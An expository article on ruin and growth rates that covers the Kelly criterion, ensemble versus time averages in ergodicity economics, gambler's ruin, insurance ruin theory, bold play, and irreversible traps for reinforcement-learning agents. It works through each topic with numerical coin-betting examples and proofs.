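# Ruin and growth rates: the Kelly criterion, ergodicity economics and irreversible loss in reinforcement learning

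## Two ways to average a gamble, and states with no way back

In gambling and investment, ruin means that a player's wealth has fallen to the level at which play must stop. A gamble can have a rising average payoff while almost everyone who keeps taking it goes broke. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed that bettors choose the stakes that make their wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. Ergodicity economics, a later research programme, builds a more general account of decisions on much the same idea. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns from rewards which actions to take, ruin takes the form of situations that the agent can enter but never leave.

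### The all-in bettor

A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bookmaker pays even money, so a winning stake doubles and a losing stake is lost. A bettor stakes everything she has on heads in every round.

After one round she holds twice her starting wealth with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. The expected value of her wealth, which is the sum of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 times her starting wealth. The rounds are independent, so each one multiplies the expected value by 1.2, and after n rounds it is 1.2ⁿ times her starting wealth. But she still has money only if she has won every round, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. In that case she holds 2ⁿ times her starting wealth.

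| Rounds | Expected wealth (start = 1) | Chance of still having money | Wealth of a bettor who still has money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 60% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 36% | 4 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 7.8% | 32 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.6% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 0.004% | 1,048,576 |

The expected value in each row is the product of the two figures to its right. After ten rounds, about 6 bettors in 1,000 hold 1,024 times their starting wealth and the other 994 hold nothing, so nobody holds the expected value of 6.19 times. That value comes entirely from the survivors, who become fewer and richer with each extra round.

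Kelly used this bet to motivate his own rule. If a gambler wins each round with probability q and always bets everything, his expected capital after N rounds is (2q)ᴺ times his starting capital. Kelly observed that no other way of staking gives a higher expected capital, but that the gambler "would be broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely". If the game stops after a fixed number of rounds, however, Kelly wrote that the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke.

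People do make this bet with real money. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. The players were largely students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms. Eighteen of them bet their whole balance on one flip. By the end, 17 of the 61 players (28%) had less than $2 left. If each of the eighteen had gone all in once, about seven would have been ruined, or somewhat more because a few bet on tails. Other erratic betting, such as raising the stake after a loss, probably accounts for some of the rest. The experimenters capped the payout at $250. Without a cap, a player who went all in on heads in each of 300 flips would have had an expected payout of $25 × 1.2³⁰⁰, or about 14 trillion trillion dollars, but only about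 a 3 in 10⁶⁷ chance of collecting anything.

### Two averages

An ensemble average is the average of a quantity over many independent copies of a process at one moment. For the coin, it is the average wealth after, say, the tenth toss of many bettors who each toss their own coin. With infinitely many bettors, the ensemble average is the expected value.

The expected value is an average over infinitely many bettors, and the average of a finite crowd can fall far below it. After 20 rounds only about one bettor in 27,000 has any money, so a simulation with 1,000 bettors would give an average of exactly zero about 96 times in 100, even though the expected value is 38 times the starting money. After 100 rounds the expected value is 83 million times the start, and the crowd would need about 1.5 × 10²² members before one survivor was likely. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using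 dynamics*, allow that the expected value can matter to a member of a large group that pools its resources. A thousand all-in bettors who agreed to split the proceeds after ten rounds would get back about six times their money on average, but a bettor on her own has no pool to share.

A time average is the average of a quantity along one run of a process as the run grows long. If a bettor stakes all her wealth on every round, her wealth doubles with each win, drops to zero at the first loss, and stays there. With probability one, its average over the rounds shrinks towards zero as she keeps playing. The time average of her wealth is therefore zero, while the ensemble average for the same bets grows without limit.

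Wealth itself is an awkward thing to average over time, because each round multiplies what the previous round left. The more useful quantity is the growth rate, which is the change in the logarithm of wealth per round. Logarithms turn the multiplications into additions, and the average of a long series of independent additions settles on its expected value (the law of large numbers). The long-run figure is the time-average growth rate:

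g = limit of (1/n) × ln(Wₙ / W₀) as n grows,

where W₀ is wealth at the start, Wₙ is wealth after n rounds and ln is the natural logarithm. For the all-in bettor each win adds ln 2, about 0.69. A loss takes her to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and no number of earlier wins makes up for that. Her time-average growth rate is minus infinity.

The two averages can also differ when nobody is wiped out. Peters and Gell-Mann use a fair coin that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. The expected value grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The time-average growth rate is therefore half of ln 0.9, or about −0.053, a loss of roughly 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected value is about 131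 times the starting wealth, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5% of hers left, and only about 14% of players are ahead. A lucky minority again accounts for most of the expected value, though wealth is much less concentrated than in the all-in game.

A process is called ergodic here if the time average of a chosen quantity equals its ensemble average, so the answer depends on the quantity chosen. In the 50/40 game the two averages are equal for the growth rate but not for wealth. The growth rate averages −0.053 both over many players in one round and over many rounds for one player. If the changes add up instead of multiplying, the two averages are equal for the ordinary change in wealth. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. On the 60/40 coin he gains an average of 20 cents a week, whether the average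 is taken over many such gamblers in one week or over many years for one of them. Kelly concluded that this man should maximise his expected winnings. "Ergodic" has other technical meanings, including one in reinforcement learning that concerns movement between states.

### States with no way back

Zero wealth in the all-in game is an absorbing state, meaning one that is never left once entered. A player with nothing to stake cannot win anything back. The 50/40 coin has no such state in theory, because 60% of a positive sum is still positive. In practice it has one, because money has a smallest unit. A typical player who starts with $100 has less than a cent after about 175 rounds.

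An absorbing state can be a good one. A player in Haghani and Dewey's experiment who reached the $250 cap also had nothing further to play for, but had won the most the game allowed. A trap is a state or set of states from which an agent can no longer reach good outcomes, whatever it does. It can be a large region in which the agent still moves from state to state. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from examples of behaviour, gives the example of a robot that has to push an object across a table and knocks it to the floor. The robot can still drive about and move its arm, but it cannot complete the task. The paper's formal definition has two conditions: every action taken in a trap state leads, with probability one, to a trap state, and no trap state is a goal.

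How fast an agent falls into such a state depends on the hazard, which is the probability of ruin in the next round, given survival so far. The all-in bettor faces a constant hazard of 0.4. A bettor with ten dollars who stakes one dollar at a time faces a hazard of zero until she is down to her last dollar, when it rises to 0.4. The chance that she ever gets there is the classical problem of gambler's ruin. With a constant hazard h, the chance of surviving n rounds is (1 − h)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows for any h above zero. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot whose direct route leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it. The chance that the robot is still working is 37% after 100 such trips and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

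### An agent that can break itself

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, often discounting later rewards. As Baumann and colleagues point out, this expectation is an average over infinitely many runs of the policy, so it is an ensemble average.

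The coin game is an MDP in which the state is the bettor's wealth, the action is her stake, and the reward is the change in her wealth. Over any fixed number of rounds, staking everything every time maximizes the expected sum of undiscounted rewards. An agent that followed this optimal policy would almost certainly go broke in a long game.

Unlike that agent, a learner usually starts without knowing the odds. The common measure of its progress is regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy it could have followed from the start. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round approaches zero, and the agent can be said to have learned its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows this slowly.

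*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest example of an agent that can permanently end its own rewards. There are two states and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in the first state and earns 1 point each time it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves to the second state and earns 0 from then on, whatever it does. Suppose it first takes b in its tenth round, when it has 9 points. Its regret is 991 after 1,000 rounds and 999,991 after a million, so the loss per round never shrinks. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. On this reading, a state in which the agent can earn at most 0.9 points a round, when it could have earned 1 elsewhere, is also a trap, though a much less serious one.

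A second world is identical except that a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in must take one of the two actions in its first round. If it takes b with probability p, it destroys itself with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so in one of the worlds its expected regret is at least half of all the available reward. No algorithm can avoid this, because the agent can only tell the worlds apart by taking an action that might destroy it.

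Physical machines are often in something like this position. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, mention a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error is recoverable, and that this assumption lets algorithms try everything. They give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

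The bettor's answer to ruin may not carry over to an agent that must learn in a world with traps. Someone who maximises the expected growth rate of her wealth will never stake all of it on the 60/40 coin, because any chance of ending at zero makes that rate minus infinity, so she needs no separate rule against going broke. But she knows the odds, knows that ruin lies at zero, and can make her stake as small as she likes. Kosoy's agent does not know which action is fatal and cannot take a small amount of b. Treating ruin as infinitely bad may also be a problem in itself. Moldovan and Abbeel note that in most environments some unlucky sequence of events has a small but nonzero chance of breaking the system. If breaking counts as minus infinity, every policy open to an agent in such an environment scores minus infinity, and the criterion cannot be used to distinguish a careful policy from a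 reckless one.

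## Gambler's ruin and the odds of surviving forever

A bettor who starts with ten dollars and stakes one dollar at a time on the 60/40 coin has only a 1.7% chance of ever going broke, even if she never stops playing. On a fair coin, she is certain to go broke eventually. Both results follow from a calculation that is more than 300 years old.

### One dollar at a time

Suppose a gambler holds i dollars, bets one dollar a round at even money, and wins each round with probability p. She stops when she reaches N dollars or has nothing left. Let u(i) be the probability that she goes broke before she reaches N. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, finds u(i) by looking one round ahead. A win takes her to i + 1 dollars and a loss takes her to i − 1, so

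u(i) = p × u(i + 1) + (1 − p) × u(i − 1),

with u(0) = 1 and u(N) = 0. Splitting the left-hand side into p × u(i) + (1 − p) × u(i) and rearranging gives

u(i) − u(i + 1) = r × [u(i − 1) − u(i)], where r = (1 − p)/p.

Each extra dollar therefore lowers the probability of ruin by r times as much as the dollar before it did. If the first dollar lowers it by d, the second lowers it by rd, the third by r²d, and so on. Together the N dollars have to lower it from 1 to 0, which fixes d at (1 − r)/(1 − rᴺ). A gambler with i dollars still lacks the reductions that the remaining N − i dollars would bring, and these add up to her probability of ruin:

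u(i) = (rⁱ − rᴺ)/(1 − rᴺ).

For a fair coin, r is 1 and the formula doesn't apply. Each extra starting dollar then lowers the probability of ruin by the same amount, 1/N, so u(i) = 1 − i/N.

N can also stand for all the money in the game, hers plus her opponent's. Letting N grow without limit then gives her chances against an opponent with unlimited money. If p is above 1/2, then r is below 1, rᴺ tends to 0, and the probability of ruin tends to rⁱ. If p is 1/2 or less, the probability of ruin tends to 1. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, works out the case of p = 0.6, where r is 2/3 and a gambler with one dollar goes broke with probability 2/3. Each extra dollar cuts that probability by a third, so it is 13% with five dollars, 1.7% with ten, and 0.03% with twenty.

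Abraham de Moivre reached the same formula in 1711 by a different route, which LibreTexts recounts. Two players stack their counters and always stake the top one. De Moivre gave the counters made-up values: r for the gambler's bottom counter, r² for the next, and so on up her pile, then continuing down her opponent's pile from the top. The opponent's top counter is therefore always worth r times as much as hers. She wins it with probability p and loses her own with probability 1 − p, and since r × p = 1 − p, her expected gain in made-up value is zero in every round. Her chance of winning everything times the value of her opponent's starting pile must then equal her chance of losing everything times the value of her own. With one counter each and p = 0.6, her counter is worth 2/3 and her opponent's 4/9, so the equation gives her a 60% chance of winning, which matches p because the game lasts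 one round. The argument assumes that a game which is fair in every round is still fair as a whole when it stops, which needs a separate proof.

### Why a fair game ruins a finite player

A gambler who keeps playing a fair game against an opponent with unlimited money is certain to go broke, even though her expected wealth never changes. Suppose first that she has $10, her opponent has $990, and they play until one of them has all the money. She loses everything with probability 99% and ends up with $1,000 with probability 1%, so her expected wealth is still $10. Against a richer opponent, she could win more but would be less likely to win. If the opponent's money is unlimited, she can never win all of it, so the game can end only when she reaches zero.

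A player who keeps betting on a fair game will eventually reach zero, because the game's swings have no limit. Sigman shows that a walk of fair one-dollar steps will eventually hit any given level, however far above or below its start. The expected time to ruin is infinite, though. After 10,000 rounds, about 8% of players who began with $10 still have money, and they hold about $125 each on average, so the ensemble average is still $10.

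A casino with finite money would eventually go broke if it took only fair bets from an endless stream of customers. An exercise in LibreTexts quotes a casino owner who thought he could remove the zeros from his roulette wheels, which would make the bets on red and black fair, and still make lots of money because people would play until they had lost it all. Most players who did that would go broke, but the occasional player who won a fortune would cancel out their losses, so the casino's average profit on those bets would be zero.

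### Hazards that fall and hazards that stay

A bettor on the 60/40 coin gains an average of 20 cents a round, so if she survives the early rounds, she can usually absorb more losses before going broke. If she starts with $10 and survives 100 rounds, she typically has about $30, and her chance of ever going broke from there is about 1 in 190,000.

The hazard falls accordingly. The table shows gamblers who start with $1 and bet $1 a round. They can go broke only in odd-numbered rounds, because that takes exactly one more loss than wins.

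| Round | Hazard, fair coin | Still playing, fair coin | Hazard, 60/40 coin | Still playing, 60/40 coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 38% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% | 9% | 46% |
| 7 | 13% | 27% | 6% | 43% |
| 101 | 1% | 8% | 0.02% | 33% |

The hazard tends to zero on both coins, but the share of gamblers still playing tends to zero on the fair coin and levels off at one third on the 60/40 coin.

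In Russian roulette, a player's earlier winnings give him no buffer against ruin. If he spins the cylinder of a six-shot revolver before each pull of the trigger, the hazard is 1/6 in every round. His chance of surviving ten rounds is about 16%, and his chance of surviving a hundred is about 1 in 83 million. A much smaller constant hazard, such as the 1% per trip that the delivery robot faces in the crowd, also drives the chance of survival toward zero, but more slowly.

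Most real players face both kinds of risk at once. Suppose that in every round of the 60/40 game there is also a 0.1% chance that the bookmaker runs off with the bettor's whole account. If she starts with $10, she still has only a 1.7% chance of losing everything through bad luck with the coin. But if she avoids that, she will eventually lose everything to the bookmaker, and about half of all such bettors will have done so within 700 rounds. A larger balance would not protect her from him, because he takes the whole account.

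### The finite-sum condition

Whether permanent survival is possible depends on how fast the hazard falls. Suppose the hazards in successive rounds are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, each below 1 and dependent only on the round number. The probability of surviving n rounds is then (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). The probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. *A product-sum lemma* (Balázs) proves this for hazards that tend to zero. If the hazards do not tend to zero, they exceed some fixed positive level infinitely often, so the sum is infinite and ruin is certain.

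One half of the proof uses the inequality 1 − h ≤ e⁻ʰ. It implies that the chance of surviving n rounds is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazards, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other half, if the sum is finite, then after some round the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2, so the chance of ruin in those rounds is also less than 1/2. The player has a positive chance of surviving each of the finitely many earlier rounds, so the chance of surviving forever is positive.

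If the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving a hazard of 1/k² is 1 − 1/k², which equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². Most of the factors cancel when these fractions are multiplied, so the chance of surviving all the hazards up to 1/n² is (n + 1)/(2n), which tends to 1/2 as n grows. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving all those up to 1/n is 1/n, which tends to zero. Both sequences of hazards shrink towards zero, but the first adds up to about 0.64 and the second has no finite sum.

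The rule also applies to the table of coin games, because each hazard there is the risk for players who have survived so far. On the fair coin the exact hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, and their sum is infinite. On the 60/40 coin the hazards eventually shrink by about 4% or more from one odd round to the next, so their sum is finite.

Spending money on safety may reduce a hazard even if wealth alone does not protect against it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that if a technology that could destroy humanity already exists, stagnation is not safe. They argue that faster development can lower the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. Whether the hazards would then fall fast enough to have a finite sum depends on how much safety the money buys.

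### Reserves in insurance

An insurance company has the same problem as the bettor. Sigman describes an insurer that earns $1 a day and on some days pays a claim of $2, so its reserve rises or falls by a dollar each day. Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér studied a more realistic model, with a steady premium income and claims that arrive at random times and vary in size. Ruin is certain unless premiums exceed expected claims. When they do, and very large claims are rare enough, Lundberg's inequality puts the probability of ruin at no more than e⁻ᴿᵘ, where u is the starting reserve and R is a positive number that depends on the premiums and claims. Cramér showed that for large reserves the probability is close to a constant times e⁻ᴿᵘ. *Ruin probability and reinsurance* (Chen, 2024) gives the exact probability for claims that follow an exponential distribution. For such claims, with premiums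 20% above expected claims, the probability of ruin is 83% with no reserve, 16% with a reserve of ten times the average claim, and 3% with a reserve of twenty times.

In the coin game, rⁱ has the same form, with R = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.41 per dollar when p = 0.6.

### Bold play and timid play

So far the stake has been fixed at a dollar. If a gambler can choose her stake, the best one depends on the odds and on what she wants. The table shows the chance of doubling $10 before going broke at different fixed stakes, on the 60/40 coin and on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red.

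| Stake | 60/40 coin: chance of doubling | 60/40 coin: average number of rounds | Roulette: chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60% | 1 | 47% |
| $5 | 69% | 4 | 45% |
| $2 | 88% | 19 | 37% |
| $1 | 98.3% | 48 | 26% |
| $0.50 | 99.97% | 100 | 11% |

Smaller stakes improve a gambler's chance of reaching a target when the game favours him, but reduce it when the game favours the house, as roulette does. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory of unfavourable games in their book *Inequalities for Stochastic Processes*. Shepp (2009) describes their gambler as a debtor whom the mafia will kill if he does not repay, and who can raise the money only at a casino. Dubins and Savage proved that he can do no better than bold play, in which he stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach his target if that is less.

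Bold play can give a gambler a much better chance of reaching a target than timid play. Meyer (2013), in lecture slides, considers a gambler who bets $1 at a time on an American roulette wheel and wants to get $100 ahead. If she starts with $500, her chance of success is less than 1 in 37,000, and the same bound holds if she starts with $1 million. In a fair game, she would succeed five times in six from $500. With bold play on the roulette wheel, she first stakes $100. If she loses, she stakes $200 of her remaining $400, and if she loses again, she stakes her last $200. Winning that bet returns her to $400, and she continues in the same way. Her chance of reaching $600 is then about 81%.

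This is because the gambler loses an average of 5.3 cents on every dollar staked. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article based on Dubins and Savage's book, derives the general result that each bet changes her expected fortune by 2p − 1 times the stake. Her chance of success is her expected final fortune divided by her target, so in an unfavourable game she wants to stake as little as possible in total. With bold play she stakes an average of $314 before the game ends, for an expected loss of about $17. With one-dollar bets she stakes an average of about $9,500, for an expected loss of nearly all her $500.

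Other strategies can do as well as bold play. For instance, a gambler with less than half of her target can play boldly for half of it first and then, if she gets there, stake everything on a single round. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a page from an online probability course, shows that this gives her exactly the same chance of reaching the target. In *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) note that bold play is still optimal if the house caps bets at, say, a third or a quarter of the target, but show that it need not be under some other caps.

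In a favourable game, every dollar staked adds to expected wealth, so the gambler wants to stake as much as possible in total before the game ends. In *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, Ross (1972) proved that if the chance p of winning each bet is at least 1/2 and bets must be whole dollars, always betting one dollar gives the best chance of reaching any target. Ross thought the result was well known but had found no published proof. One-dollar bets also give the best chance of surviving any given number of rounds, but this second result fails in unfavourable games. If a gambler with $2 wins only 10% of the time and wants to play at least five rounds, one-dollar bets give her a 4.4% chance. Staking both dollars at once and then betting one at a time raises her chance to 10%.

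If the house has no minimum bet, a favourable game has no best strategy for reaching a target. Random shows that a gambler can bring her chance of reaching it as close to 1 as she likes by making her bets smaller, but smaller bets take longer. On the 60/40 coin, doubling $10 takes about 48 rounds with one-dollar bets and about 5,000 with one-cent bets. Minimising the probability of ruin does not determine how much she should bet, since a smaller stake is always safer. The Kelly criterion does give a definite stake, because it also accounts for how fast her money grows.

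## The Kelly criterion

A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth after the bet. On the 60/40 coin, which pays even money, she stakes 20%, and her wealth grows by about 2% a round in the long run.

### From products to sums

Suppose a bettor stakes the same fraction f of her current wealth in every round. At even money, each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, so after n rounds with H heads and T tails she has

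Wₙ = W₀ × (1 + f)ᴴ × (1 − f)ᵀ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives her growth rate so far:

(1/n) × ln(Wₙ/W₀) = (H/n) × ln(1 + f) + (T/n) × ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads settles on p, the probability of winning, and the share of tails settles on 1 − p. With probability one, the long-run growth rate is therefore

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

The same expression is the expected change in log wealth over a single round, so a bettor who looks only one round ahead and maximises expected log wealth also gets the fastest long-run growth. The slope of g is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which falls steadily as the stake rises and reaches zero at f = 2p − 1, or 0.2 for the 60/40 coin.

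| Stake | Growth rate per round | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails (start = 1) | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 | 339 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

Expected wealth rises with the stake until the bettor stakes everything, but the growth rate peaks at a stake of 20%. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time has 1 − f² of her original wealth after one win and one loss, which is 99% at a stake of 10% and 84% at a stake of 40%. The benefit of the favourable odds grows in proportion to the stake, while the damage from swings in wealth grows roughly with its square.

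*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) describes the critical stake at which a bettor's growth rate is zero. For the 60/40 coin it is about 39% of her wealth. Her wealth grows without limit if she always stakes less than this, and shrinks towards zero if she always stakes more, even though every bet is in her favour. At exactly the critical stake, it swings ever more widely between very large and very small values.

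Kelly said he used the logarithm only because log wealth adds up from bet to bet, and that the choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He also said the theory holds only if the gambler can reinvest his profits and vary the amount he bets.

### Other odds

If a winning bet pays a profit of b dollars for each dollar staked, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf, and the growth rate is p × ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f). Its slope is zero at

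f = (bp − (1 − p))/b.

The numerator is the expected profit on each dollar staked. If it is negative, the bettor should stay out. Dividing by b makes the stake smaller on long shots. A horse with a 10% chance of winning that pays 11 to 1 has the same expected profit as the 60/40 coin, 20 cents on the dollar, but the Kelly stake is only 1.8% of wealth. A bettor who staked 20% of her wealth on such a horse in every race would lose about 8% of her wealth per race in the long run. The formula also equals p − (1 − p)/b, so the stake is always smaller than the probability of winning, as *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out.

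Thorp extends the formula to bets that win b dollars or lose a dollars for each dollar staked, where a need not be 1. The fraction of wealth to stake is then the expected profit per dollar divided by a × b. In the coin game that adds 50% or takes away 40%, this gives 0.05/(0.4 × 0.5), or 25%. A player who stakes all her wealth on every toss loses about 5% a round, while one who stakes a quarter of her current wealth each time gains about 0.6% a round.

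The formula also works when the odds change between rounds. Gains in log wealth add across rounds, so the bettor maximises total growth by applying the formula to each round separately. A card counter at blackjack does roughly this when she raises her stake as the remaining cards become more favourable. When a bettor places several bets at once, the best stake on each depends slightly on the others. For two independent 60/40 coins tossed at the same time, Thorp's formula gives 19.2% on each instead of 20%.

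### The value of a tip

Kelly worked at Bell Labs, and his paper was about communication. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, but the rate mattered because of a theorem about encoding messages. Kelly wanted to show that it matters even without encoding.

He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the original odds. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything and doubles his money on each game. If it is right with probability q, his best stake is 2q − 1, and with logarithms to base 2 his growth rate is

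1 + q × log₂ q + (1 − q) × log₂ (1 − q).

This equals Shannon's rate for that channel, in bits per game. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, which gives the same 2% growth as the 60/40 coin. If it is right 90% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits, and the gambler's money grows by about 44% a game.

The result extends to races with many horses. Odds are fair if the return on each dollar staked is the inverse of the horse's chance of winning, so a horse with a one-in-four chance returns four dollars. At fair odds, the gambler's best growth rate without tips is zero. Kelly proved that the best growth rate with tips at these odds equals the mutual information between the tips and the race results, which is the average amount, in bits, by which learning a tip reduces uncertainty about the result.

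*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) considers a gambler who spreads all her money over the horses in a race. Each race multiplies her wealth by the share she put on the winner, divided by the probability that the bookmaker's odds imply. Suppose four horses have equal chances, the odds reflect this, and a tip tells her which pair contains the winner. She puts half her money on each horse in that pair. The multiplier is 1/2 divided by 1/4, so she doubles her money whichever of the two wins. The tip cuts four possibilities to two, which is one bit of information, so one bit lets her double her money.

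If the odds are not fair but the track takes no cut, the gambler should still split his money according to the true probabilities given the tip. Kelly noted that this means ignoring the posted odds. Mispriced odds give him some growth even without a tip, and the tip raises the growth rate by the mutual information.

When the track takes a cut, the gambler does better to keep some of his money unstaked. He may also bet on a horse that loses money on average. Suppose horse A has a 60% chance of winning and pays even money, like the coin. Horse B has a 30% chance and returns three dollars per dollar staked, so a dollar bet on B returns 90 cents on average. Horse C has a 10% chance and returns five dollars per dollar staked. Kelly's method puts 30% of the gambler's wealth on A, 10% on B and nothing on C. The bet on B acts as insurance because it pays out in races that A loses, which lets the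 gambler stake more on A. His growth rate rises from 2.0% a race with bets on A alone to 2.7%.

### Breiman's theorems

Kelly proved that his gambler would eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who always bets some other fixed proportions. He left open whether a bettor could do better by changing her stakes with time or with past results. Breiman (1961) showed in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that in the long run she could not. He assumed that the bettors play independent repetitions of one game with finitely many outcomes and can divide money as finely as they like.

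One of his theorems compares a Kelly bettor with any rival who bets on the same outcomes and never risks losing everything in one round. The rival's expected growth in each round never exceeds the Kelly bettor's. If the differences between the two add up to infinity, then almost surely the Kelly bettor's wealth divided by the rival's grows without limit. If their sum is finite, the ratio converges to a finite value.

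Like the condition for surviving forever, this one depends on whether an endless sum is finite. On the 60/40 coin, someone who always stakes 10% falls short by about 0.005 a round, so the total is infinite and she ends up infinitely far behind. Someone who stakes 10% for fifty rounds and then switches to 20% has a total shortfall of about 0.25. After the switch, her wealth stays a fixed multiple of the Kelly bettor's, which may be above or below one. If a bettor approaches the Kelly stake gradually, whether her total is finite depends on how fast she does so. Near 20%, the shortfall is about half the square of the error in the stake, so the total is finite if her error in round k is 0.1/k but infinite if it is 0.1/√k.

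Later writers call a strategy "essentially different" if it falls behind in this way. Thorp explains that the Kelly strategy's expected lead in log wealth must grow faster than the standard deviation of that lead. Any fixed fraction other than Kelly's meets this test.

Breiman's other main result concerns the expected time a bettor needs to reach a goal in a favourable game. In the limit of large goals, no strategy has a shorter expected time than Kelly betting. Whatever the goal, the Kelly bettor's expected time exceeds the shortest possible by at most a fixed number of rounds. The proof of the limit requires that the possible changes in log wealth are not all whole multiples of a single number. Breiman showed that among coins this condition fails only for certain irrational values of p, so it holds for the 60/40 coin. By Thorp's approximation, which divides the logarithm of the goal by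 the growth rate, a Kelly bettor on this coin takes about 343 rounds to multiply her money by 1,000. With a stake of 10% she would take about 459.

The Kelly stake can be larger than necessary when a bettor is close to her goal. At even odds, a bettor with $95 who wants $100 needs to stake only $5, even if the Kelly stake is $19. Breiman could not find the strategy that reaches a given goal soonest, but he conjectured that the bettor should use the Kelly stake until she passes some threshold and then stake just enough to reach the goal.

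### "Almost surely" at a finite date

"Almost surely" means with probability one. The Kelly bettor never pulls ahead in some infinite sequences of tosses, such as one that lands heads every time when the rival bets more, but together these sequences have probability zero. In every other sequence, she is at least a million times richer than her rival from some round onward. That round differs from sequence to sequence, and no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough to reach it.

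After only a few rounds, the Kelly bettor may well be more likely to trail a rival than to lead. After one round of the 60/40 game, anyone who staked more than the Kelly stake of 20% is ahead of her with probability 60%. After two rounds, anyone who staked less than 20% is ahead with probability 64%, because a smaller stake does better unless both tosses are heads. Thorp found that for an even-money coin with nearly any other probability of heads, some other stake also beats Kelly more than half the time over two rounds.

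The Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead grows slowly. In the 60/40 game, she beats someone who stakes 10% about 70% of the time over 100 rounds, and about 94% of the time over 1,000 rounds. With a smaller edge, her chance grows much more slowly. Thorp considers a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. The probability that the Kelly bettor leads a rival who stakes 1% is only about 69% after 10,000 bets, and reaches 98% after 160,000.

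Breiman also proved weaker guarantees for finite dates. At any date, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1, so the rival has at most a 10% chance of being at least ten times richer. Someone who bets everything on the first toss then has 5/3 of the Kelly bettor's wealth with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, which makes the expected ratio exactly 1. For coin tossing, Breiman also compared Kelly betting with strategies designed to reach a particular sum by toss n. The Kelly bettor's chance of reaching the sum can be lower, but the largest gap over all possible sums shrinks to zero as n grows. In short games, the gap can matter to someone with a fixed target. For example, Thorp notes that the only way to turn $1 into $1,024 in ten tosses is to stake everything every time.

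### No ruin, but deep losses

A Kelly bettor never stakes all her money on a bet that can lose. With the 60/40 coin, she still has 80% of her money after each loss. If money can be divided without limit, she can lose any number of times in a row and still have money to bet.

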